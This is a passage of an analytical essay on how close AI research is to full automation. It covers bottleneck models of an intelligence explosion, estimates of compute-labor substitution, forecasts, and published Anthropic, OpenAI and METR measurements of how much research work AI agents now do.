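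The 13 percent threshold assumes that σ is exactly 1, so human tasks can't become a bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues make the same assumption in their example of an explosion with half of the tasks automated. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important, but they show that sufficiently fast automation can offset them. This agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition, and it means the share of tasks automated at any one moment doesn't by itself determine whether an explosion happens.

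Their best-known simulation reaches a singularity within six years, with 5 percent of tasks automated in most of the economy. But it assumes full automation of software research, where the loop is fastest, and it leaves out bottlenecks. Even past the threshold, an explosion could take many decades if the loops are only just strong enough.

### A forecast of 99 percent automation

Fast partial automation could also transform research without an explosion. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, written by Thomas Kwa in February 2026, makes assumptions that are meant to be conservative. People always keep some of the tasks, and σ is 0. Software efficiency, S, improves according to

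dS/dt = (L/(1 − a))^p · C^q · S^(1 − β)

where L is human labor, C is computing power, and p and q are the weights of labor and computing power in research.

Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, p is only about 0.2. Going from 98 to 99 percent automation still doubles the human labor available for each remaining task, but it makes software progress only about 15 percent faster. Most of the weight is on computing power, which keeps growing in this model.

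The share of work that is automated follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C times S, increases. Raising that share from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Once most of the work is automated, each further increase by the same factor automates about 63 percent of the work people still do.

Kwa guessed that AI had automated between 25 and 50 percent of the work in January 2026. Getting from the middle of that range to 99 percent takes about five of these steps. A middle-sized step is about a 17-fold increase in effective compute, which was growing about 13-fold a year. Each step would therefore take 13 months, and AI would reach 99 percent in late 2031. The full model, in which the growth of chips slows after 2029, gives a median date in 2032. By 2035 most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research, although the growth rate of software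 efficiency doesn't keep rising.

Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact date it predicts. Slower automation and faster diminishing returns delay that date most. The median date moves to 2036 only if going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute.

Some newer data point to an earlier date. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company, according to Newsroom America. If effective compute also grew twice as fast from then on, the rough calculation above would reach 99 percent around 2029. But the assessment covers only one company, and METR noted that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

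Longer time horizons don't directly change the forecast, because Kwa deliberately left them out of the model as too poorly defined. Naam's comparison and the failed test designs suggest that real research, especially the parts that need judgment, is harder to automate than benchmark scores imply. If each gain in effective compute automates less work than Kwa assumed, the forecast date moves back toward 2032 or later, even if models improve twice as fast.

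## The case that other limits take over once people are out of the way

Taking people out of the research cycle speeds it up only until the next slowest step limits it. Suppose people work for 95 hours of a 100-hour cycle, and an experiment that nobody can shorten runs on chips for the other five. Even if AI does all of the people's work instantly, the cycle still takes five hours, so research goes at most 20 times faster.

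The last percent of automation is then worth much less. When AI does 99 percent of the people's work, research is already 16.8 times as fast, so full automation makes it only 19 percent faster. The arithmetic is the same as when checking takes 5 percent of the time AI saves.

Those five hours could stand for a shortage of chips for experiments, the difficulty of dividing research among many workers, the months it takes to train a new model, or a shortage of data.

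### Chips for experiments

Abundant AI workers can produce plenty of ideas and code, but a company still has to run experiments to find out which ideas work. The workers can partly replace experiments with more thinking, for instance by designing each one better or stopping failing ones early. Another elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily research labor can replace experimental compute.

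Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the ceilings for a simple case where labor and compute have equal weight and the stock of chips is fixed. The middle column applies the same formula to a company with 1,000 times its present labor.

| σ between labor and compute | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labor | Speed-up with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
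| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times. Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, because they mostly come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than of having smarter or faster ones.

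Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from AI companies to estimate how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, with figures on staff, wages, computing prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If companies responded by buying far more computing per researcher, that suggests the two are easy to substitute.

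Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which would mean that a fixed stock of chips never caps progress. They then counted experiments near the size of a company's largest training runs, on the theory that only those show whether an idea will work in the next big model. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

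An invented example shows how the same history can lead to both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies buy 100 times as much of it per researcher. If we measure raw computing, companies have responded strongly to the lower price, and σ is 2. But suppose the largest training runs have also become 100 times bigger. An experiment as large as one of those runs now costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet companies still buy enough computing for each researcher to run as many as before. Measured in these experiments, σ is 0, because companies haven't cut back in response to the higher price.

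Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company and in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate closer to nine times as much computing for research as for training. An error in the ratio would not distort the results if it were constant, but it would if the ratio changed over the decade.

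The first estimate drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but in their model the outcome depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. Above 1, full automation strengthens the feedback loop as Aghion and colleagues describe. Below 1, the extra AI workers eventually stop helping, and progress keeps accelerating only if each proportional improvement in software makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

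The dispute is largely about whether small experiments are good enough. Forethought argues that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, provided the models in those experiments don't have to grow. It adds that over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments by the end, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good objection to a σ of exactly zero, but a weaker one to a σ of 0.5, because the number of researchers was growing too.

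Some discoveries require large models. Training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-2, so a laboratory that experimented only on tiny models could have missed it. A company might deal with this by settling for a final model trained with a thousandth of the computing power, which would let it run many experiments at nearly full size. By one rough estimate, it would give up about four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if its research had become 20 times faster.

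The people who run the experiments mostly expect chips to be the limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered the scenario that Davidson and Houlden also use, in which 30 fast copies replace each person, but with computing power for experiments growing as usual. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments because of a lack of chips.

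The five researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labor would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster. In the formula behind the table, that range corresponds to a σ between roughly 0.5 and 0.93, so the interviews do little to narrow down σ. The researchers disagreed most about how much AI could speed up work by dividing staff and chips better among projects. One expected this to speed up a whole project by 5 percent, and another expected a factor of 10 to 100. The group was also small and recruited through the interviewers' own contacts. The scenario gave the AI workers their own chips, whereas a real company would have to divide its chips between the AI workers and the experiments.

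That division gives a company limited room to expand its experiments. If AI workers use half of its chips and better software lets them run on fewer, the company can use the freed chips for experiments. But even moving all of the workers' chips to experiments would only double its experimental compute.

#### The slow company and the automated one

A thought experiment about three imaginary companies is meant to show that the lowest guesses are too low. Each company has a total of 10 million chip-years of computing power, but their staffs are very different.

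| Company | Researchers and engineers | Quality | Working time | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800 | Median employee of a leading AI company | 1 week | 500 million |
| Normal | 4,000 | Similar to leading AI companies now | 1 year | 10 million |
| Automated | 200,000 | Among the world's 100 best | 50 years | 200,000 |

The automated company's 50 years represent AI that works 50 times faster than people during one calendar year. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one. A rough estimate in the argument is that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's progress. The automated company's lead over the normal one is as large in speed as the normal company's lead over the slow one, and larger in number of workers. Its progress should therefore be at least ten times as fast as the normal company's, and the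 argument's best estimate is 20 times.

The obvious objection is that losing a necessary input hurts more than gaining extra helps, as the formula with σ below 1 implies. One reply is to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people do. A normal company would look to them the way the automated company looks to us, and they could raise the same objection against it. Anyone who expects the gains to run out at the present human level therefore has to explain why that level is the limit.

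One explanation is that companies have fitted their methods to the mix of people and chips they have. A slow company placed in the present world couldn't finish an ordinary training run in its week. If it had always had few people and enormous numbers of chips, it would have found ways to work with that mix, and the gap would be smaller. The automated company could adapt too, and Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI might reorganize its research in days or weeks. The comparison makes a speed-up of only two times hard to believe, but we can't use it to tell whether the speed-up would be 8 or 20 times, or whether progress would keep accelerating afterward.

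Forethought estimates that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case a limited supply of chips would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop the later ones. It puts the chance that software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10 to 40 percent. Direct measurement would be better than any of these guesses. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill suggest randomizing researchers' computing budgets.

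### Dividing the work

Even with more than enough chips, a company can make full use of a million AI researchers only if it can split its research into a million useful pieces. Trammell treats the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine research as a technology. On this view, the amount of useful research is limited by the smaller of the labor a company has and the labor its methods let it use at once. Better tools for running AI agents as a team let the company use more labor at once.

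A company can't get around this by trying everything at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. The company has to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results.

Suppose useful research has to grow by 50 percent with each doubling of software quality to keep progress at a steady pace, and each doubling also gives the company twice as many AI workers. If the company can use all of them, progress gets a third faster with each doubling. If its methods limit the growth in useful research to 75 percent, progress gets 17 percent faster with each doubling. If they limit it to 50 percent, automation may raise the pace at first, but the pace then stays the same.

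The case for an explosion based on the returns to research, r, relies on historical estimates of how progress responded to more researchers when there were only thousands of them. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of using them has. This weakens the case, because past data then contain little information about what happens when researchers are plentiful and using them is the main difficulty.

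Copies of one AI system also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI developers could eventually make their systems more varied than any human team, but the copies are much less varied at present.

The limit applies to the number of researchers, not to their speed or ability. An AI that thinks 50 times faster finishes a chain of dependent thoughts in a fiftieth of the time, without any need to divide or coordinate the work. Better judgment about what to try also helps without adding anyone to the team. The limit is therefore most serious for forecasts in which the speed-up comes mainly from adding researchers.

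A limit on usable labor also changes how much the last human tasks hold back research. Suppose a company can usefully employ no more than 1,000 times its human labor at once. By Tadepalli's formula, if σ between human and automated tasks is 0.5, automating the last percent of tasks raises research output by only 8 percent, however many more AI workers the company could run. If σ is 0, it still raises output tenfold.

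### The time each generation takes

More workers and chips don't help if each new system has to exist before it can improve the next one. Ord shows that this matters for the most extreme forecasts, in which AI capabilities rise toward infinity by a particular date.

When each AI system helps build the next, progress comes in steps. Capabilities can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many steps fit in before it, so the steps have to get shorter quickly enough. If the first step takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. But if the steps take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they don't fit into any finite time, even though each is shorter than the one before.

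Larger gains per step can't make up for this. Suppose each step takes at least a month and squares the system's capability, which starts at 2. After a year, capability could be a number with more than 1,200 digits, but it would still be finite. The usual equations don't capture this limit because they treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better system could start work on its successor immediately.

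A minimum step length therefore rules out an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, but not under Chan and colleagues' looser definition, which is years of progress in a few months. If each step takes three months and doubles capability, capability grows 16-fold a year for as long as improvements last. Ord points out that AI research at ten times the human pace would make a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even without a singularity.

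Training is the obvious obstacle to shorter steps. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a leading training run at about three months. It argues that a company can shorten its runs by using part of each efficiency gain to save time rather than to train a better model. If training becomes twice as efficient, for example, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time.

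Forethought's central estimate is that software has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to keep up, training also has to take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling and makes acceleration take about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, so it slows the fastest scenarios most.

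The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought modeled this case with software efficiency initially doubling about once a month. The table gives the months from full automation until capabilities become infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
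|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row also starts at a faster pace. All of these figures depend on the assumption that training time can keep shrinking toward zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. As Trammell pointed out, extra chips do little to shorten a single run. If training time cannot fall below some minimum, the later stages in the table would turn into fast but steady exponential growth.

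Companies can also improve a model without training a new one. They can train the existing model further, give it better tools and instructions, or make it cheaper to run. Some of these improvement loops take seconds. Forethought left such improvements out of its estimates that account for retraining, and thinks that large ones could allow a very fast explosion. Ord expects the shortest loops to stop producing gains soon, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions is still limited by the underlying model. The likely result is bursts of quick improvement between training runs, and the size of each burst will depend on how much a finished model can still be improved.

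### Data

AI systems learn from records of what people have written and done, and many skills have few such records. Reed (2026) makes the broadest version of this argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed argues that programming is unusual because the text programmers produce is the work itself. In most other jobs the text only describes the work, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

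Reed doesn't think learning more from each example would solve this, since there may be no examples to learn from. Simulation has a similar problem, because an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is any good. Even in programming, on one well-known test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. And some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a product.

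This is mainly an argument that automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. A company could still do AI research very fast and produce systems that are good at it. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, also reports a claim by Reed about the loop itself. Reed argues that people learn to design experiments, judge which directions are promising and run huge computing clusters largely through experience, and that much of what they know has never been written down.

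The article also quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for training AI. Building them takes scarce experts, and McIntyre warns that companies that rush will "just produce slop". Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) partly agrees, accepting that missing data could delay the full automation of AI research because there are plenty of records of code but very few of good research judgment. If so, a lack of data helps explain why the last human tasks take so long to automate.

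Forethought mainly disagrees about what happens afterward. It expects the quantity of data to matter little, because better software gets the same ability from less computing and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. It takes two other problems more seriously. The first is that AI learns from the best human work, so once it is better than the best people, it has to produce its own better examples. The second is that it will invent techniques nobody has written about. Present AI systems understand their own basic design partly because people have written millions of explanations of it, and a new design would start with none.

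Forethought argues that both problems make every step of progress harder by about the same amount, so they slow an explosion but don't stop progress from accelerating. In its example, AI would otherwise go from human level to somewhat above it in four months, and from there to superintelligence in one month. If missing data make each step take 50 percent longer, the steps take six months and six weeks. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

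That conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same. In the example, progress would stop accelerating only if the shortage made the second step take six times as long, so the argument leaves room for a good deal of error. But one reader of the essay described how the handicap could persist. Judgment about research goes out of date as the field moves, and AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn something new. The faster the field moved, the more often AI systems would have to relearn that judgment. Whether this is a serious problem depends on how soon AI research produces systems that learn from as few examples as people do, and nobody has good evidence on that.

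Forethought's answer to Reed about the rest of the economy also relies on such systems. The method that trained a chess model can also learn Go, even though the chess model itself can't play it, and an efficient learning method developed inside a data center could likewise work outside it. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, such a method would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Learning a job this way is plausible when feedback is quick, but much less so for work such as running a company for decades, where the recordings would end long before anyone knew which decisions had been right.

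### What the last percent is still worth

In the example at the start of this section, the speedup from removing people depended on the ratio of the remaining human time to the time that nobody could shorten. If people still take h hours, the fixed part takes f hours, and machines do their part in no time, removing the people makes the cycle 1 + h/f times as fast. The table gives the results.

| Fixed part of the original cycle | Speed-up with 99 percent of human work automated | Speed-up with all of it automated | Gain from the last percent |
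|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4.8 | 5 | 4 percent |
| 5 percent | 16.8 | 20 | 19 percent |
| 1 percent | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
| 0.1 percent | 91 | 1,000 | 11 times |

Automating the last percent of the work therefore hardly matters in cycles built around a three-month training run, unless people delay the run by weeks. It can matter a great deal in cycles that take minutes, such as revising an agent's instructions, because one human approval may take longer than all the other steps combined. The same company has both kinds of cycle, so how much it could gain from removing people depends on which cycle it removes them from.

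A chip shortage limits research less abruptly, because thinking can partly replace experiments. Suppose AI labor is 1,000 times human labor and nothing can replace the missing human work, so automating the last percent raises the labor available for research from 100 to 1,001 times the human level. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and experimental compute is 0.5, research speeds up by about 1 percent. At 0.83 it speeds up by about 74 percent, and at 1 by a factor of 3.2. The shortage makes the last percent irrelevant only at the low end of the estimates for σ.

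These figures assume that AI does the last tasks faster than people but no better. When chips are scarce, the quality of the work can matter more than its speed. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee. One of the last human tasks may be choosing which experiments to run. An AI that chose better than people do could get more out of the same chips, which would make automating that task worth far more than the hours it saves.

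The limits can also loosen. If faster chips cut the five hours of computing in the example to two and a half, the gain from automating the last percent of human work would double from 19 to 38 percent.

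## How much of AI research people still do

No AI company has published the share of its research work that people still do, so outsiders can't say exactly how close AI research is to the last few percent of automation. But Anthropic and OpenAI have published related figures, and outside researchers have tested AI agents on open-ended research. Together, this evidence indicates that the human share is far above 2 percent. Much of what people still do is decide which questions to pursue and which results to believe.

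### Anthropic's task inventory

The most complete figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including internal documents and staff messages, and sorted them into the 378 categories that Favaro and Wright weighted by staff time. One Claude model investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in that work from 0 to 5.

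The scale comes from Epoch AI. At level 2, AI gives useful help, but a person does most of the work and reviews everything. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work, while a person directs it closely, makes the decisions and fits the parts together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, AI needs little or no human involvement.

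By these ratings, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so roughly 64 percent was at level 3.

The automated share could be higher or lower than the 26 percent, because people still spend time on the tasks that Claude leads, and Claude does a good deal of the work at level 3.

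The rise since February may also overstate how much AI's part in the work grew. If AI's part in every task grew at the same steady pace, and a quarter of the tasks happened to cross the line between levels 3 and 4 in the same six months, the index would jump from 0 to 25 percent even though nothing had sped up. The actual jump shows that many tasks were close to that line in February, but Claude wasn't necessarily doing 26 times as much of the work by August.

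Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of these figures, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The mid-2027 date follows if the trend continues. Near-full automation requires tasks to move from level 4 to level 5, and since no tasks are at level 5, there is no trend to extrapolate for that step. Even if Claude led every task, a human share of 2 percent would leave people just over a minute to supervise each hour's worth of work.

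### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI measures how often its AI agents finish the tasks researchers give them. According to its September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

The newer figures come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published in November. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), reports these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

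| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79 percent |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | – | 25 percent |

The last two rows show that agents are much better at watching a training run than at writing the code that serves a model to users. Both tasks are engineering, so it would be a mistake to treat engineering as one skill that AI either has or lacks.

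These rates can overstate the automated share because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If a researcher never asks an agent which project to start, that decision isn't counted as a failure. OpenAI's September analysis found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced, but this is weak evidence about how much time planning takes, because a decision that takes a week to reach may take one sentence to write down.

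The rates can also understate the share of work AI does, because they count only unaided successes. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If a person spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task, AI has still done about 97 percent of the work.

Hours of agent work also don't show how much of the research people still do, because an agent can spend an hour on something a person would do in five minutes, or the reverse. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day its research staff worked, which is about three quarters of their combined working time.

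The direction of change is clearer than the current level of automation. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could not finish alone fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every seven months, it would take more than five years to reach 2 percent. If success instead followed an S-shaped curve, like the one in Kwa's forecast for METR, it would take a little over two years. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and both calculations cover only the kinds of task that researchers already hand over to agents.

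### Why 90 percent of the code is not 90 percent of the research

People easily misread figures about code. When Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, a widely shared post took this to mean that 80 percent of its engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) pointed out that the figure measured code, not headcount.

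The share of code that AI writes is also different from the share of research time it saves. Suppose writing code used to take 40 percent of a laboratory's staff time. If AI writes 90 percent of the code, it has taken over at most 36 percent of the work, and by Amdahl's law research can go at most 1.6 times as fast. If people also need a third of the time they saved to read what AI wrote, the limit falls to about 1.3 times.

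The total amount of code grows as well. Suppose engineers keep writing 1,000 lines a week while AI adds 9,000 lines of charts and test scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI then writes 90 percent of the code but has taken over none of the engineers' old work. This is partly why a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that AI could write 90 percent of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive. AI models have improved a lot since then, so the guess may be out of date, but we still can't tell what share of the work AI does from its share of the code without knowing what that code replaced.

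AI took over coding first, much as researchers had expected. David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), and they considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Company figures are most informative about engineering, so the best evidence on the rest of the work comes from tests in which agents had to do research from beginning to end.

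### Tests of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the results in detail.

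Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, chips for experiments, internet access and AI reviewers that could criticize its drafts. The original researchers graded the finished papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as fixing a bug in the agent software, extending a deadline and asking for clearer writing. This beat expectations, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted before the test that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

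The agents also started with sensible ideas, close to those the human researchers had first tried, but dropped them after weak tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

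More criticism didn't help much. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it caught many of the faults that human experts later found. But it listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They still needed a person to decide which of forty complaints meant starting again.

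Kirgis and colleagues suggest that progress could speed up if AI can reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then use its judgments to train AI to do better research. Their test can't show whether AI can tell the difference, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures in a further run on one of the questions, so the problem was not limited to one model. Stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended in this way and how much is improving a known score. These failures leave people a smaller share of the work if Clark is right that most progress comes from methodical engineering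 than if Lambert is right that the hard part is making many improvements work together.

In November, Epoch AI tried six newer models on real tasks from its own work. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that top its index of benchmark scores.

Even when an AI nearly completes a task, a person may still have to do much of the work. If a report has the right data but misses the main finding, someone has to understand the whole analysis to notice. Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't build leading models, so its tasks are better evidence about analysis and writing than about training runs.

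### The work that remains

OpenAI's September post grouped the work of the company's agents into the six stages of Epoch AI's task list. That breakdown and the tests together give a rough picture of which work people do and which work agents do in late 2026.

| Stage | What AI agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Little of the high-level planning | Set priorities, divide chips and staff among projects, end projects |
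| Design | Propose sensible hypotheses and plan experiments | Choose which questions are worth asking, invent new methods |
| Build | Write most of the code | Specify what it should do, handle the harder systems, review |
| Run | Watch most training runs and fix many faults | Deal with unusual failures, decide whether to scale up or stop |
| Analyze | Process results and find many errors | Recognize the key finding, judge whether the evidence is good enough |
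| Communicate | Write complete drafts | Make the point clear, remove unsupported conclusions |

The human share of building and running in AI research is shrinking quickly. In seven months, OpenAI's agents more than doubled their unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Several OpenAI teams have also seen attendance fall at the office hours they held for researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them.

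Nobody has published two comparable measurements of how much people still do in choosing questions, recognizing key findings and judging results, so it is unknown how fast their part is shrinking. There are only hints. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been handing over longer and higher-level tasks. At Anthropic, less than a tenth of the work was below level 3, so either these kinds of judgment take up less than a tenth of staff time, or Claude already does large parts of some of them, or both. If they do take up so little time, the work that is hardest for AI is a small share of the total, which supports the view that automation will finish quickly.

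Some human tasks may also disappear without AI learning to do them. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarize key findings, which AI researchers might not need if they can share results in other ways. OpenAI, by contrast, expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

### Where today's figures fall on the curve

To use Anthropic's ratings in the speed-up formula, we need to know how much time people still spend on the work at each level, as a percentage of what the same work took them without AI. Anthropic hasn't published this, so the table uses three guesses. Each row gives the percentage, and the last two columns show how much faster research could go with unlimited AI labor.

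| Guess | Led by AI (26 percent of work) | Collaboration (64 percent) | Lower levels (10 percent) | Human share | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 25 | 70 | 24 percent | 4.1 | 17 |
| Middle | 10 | 50 | 90 | 44 percent | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| High | 25 | 75 | 95 | 64 percent | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Different guesses would change these numbers a lot, but only extreme ones would give 98 percent automation. To reach that level, people would have to spend less than two minutes on each hour's worth of collaborative work, even if they spent no time on the tasks Claude leads or on those below level 3. That is hard to reconcile with close direction, in which a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.

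If σ is 0, automating one more percent of the work raises the limit by about 2 percent at the middle guess, but doubles it when automation goes from 98 to 99 percent. So Anthropic as a whole isn't yet at the point where each additional percent matters that much, although a single project may already be if agents do nearly everything and wait for one approval.

Larger estimates of AI's effect don't contradict this, because a laboratory can have very productive researchers and still be far from the last few percent of automation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before that AI may be making the company's research labor about ten times as productive. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times. With a tenfold gain, people could be doing at most a tenth of the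 work if σ is 0, but up to 32 percent if σ is 0.5 and up to 41 percent at Tadepalli's 0.61.

### What a trustworthy measure would need

To measure directly how much of the research people still do, a company would need to record, for each kind of task, how long it took people before AI and how long they now spend instructing, checking and correcting the AI that does it. Ratings are too coarse for this, because a task that needs one minute of supervision per hour and a task that needs ten can both be at level 4. If all research were like the first task, it could go ten times as fast as if it were all like the second.

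The list of tasks has to allow for change. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes the work a company does. The company could keep its old tasks on the list and add new ones only if research would stop without them. The 9,000 lines of extra charts would then not count, while a required review of the agents' output would count as human work.

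Models should not rate their own work. If Claude is too lenient on its own work, Anthropic's index is too high. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were harsh on their own drafts, but two poor papers are not enough evidence to rule out leniency. People could rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often their ratings differed from the model's.

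A company could also test the ratings by experiment. It would pick tasks at random, let agents finish them with no human help after the first request, and mix the results with work that people had supervised. Staff who didn't know which results were supervised would judge whether each was good enough to use. The proportion of unsupervised results that passed, weighted by working time, would be close to the automated share. The experiment would also reveal tasks that people still supervise only out of habit. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a related request for credible measurements of how much AI speeds up a company's own staff, which it describes as hard but doable.

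Outsiders would need to see enough evidence to check how much of AI research people still do. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to internal data so they can monitor measures like its index. METR had unusual access for its assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

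Near full automation, errors in the ratings would matter more than sample size. If the tasks count equally and the ratings are correct, a sample of 15,000 tasks is large enough to measure a 1 percent share to within about 0.2 percentage points. But if raters wrongly marked one task in a hundred as fully automated, a laboratory at 98 percent automation would report 99 percent.

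## Whether automation has sped up AI progress so far

AI's share of research work has grown quickly since early 2026, but the bottleneck argument predicts only a small effect on progress until that share is large. Human labor is only one input to research, and research is only one source of better models. A gain in research labor therefore produces a smaller gain in research output, and a still smaller gain in what the models can do.

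### Why doubling progress takes far more than double the labor

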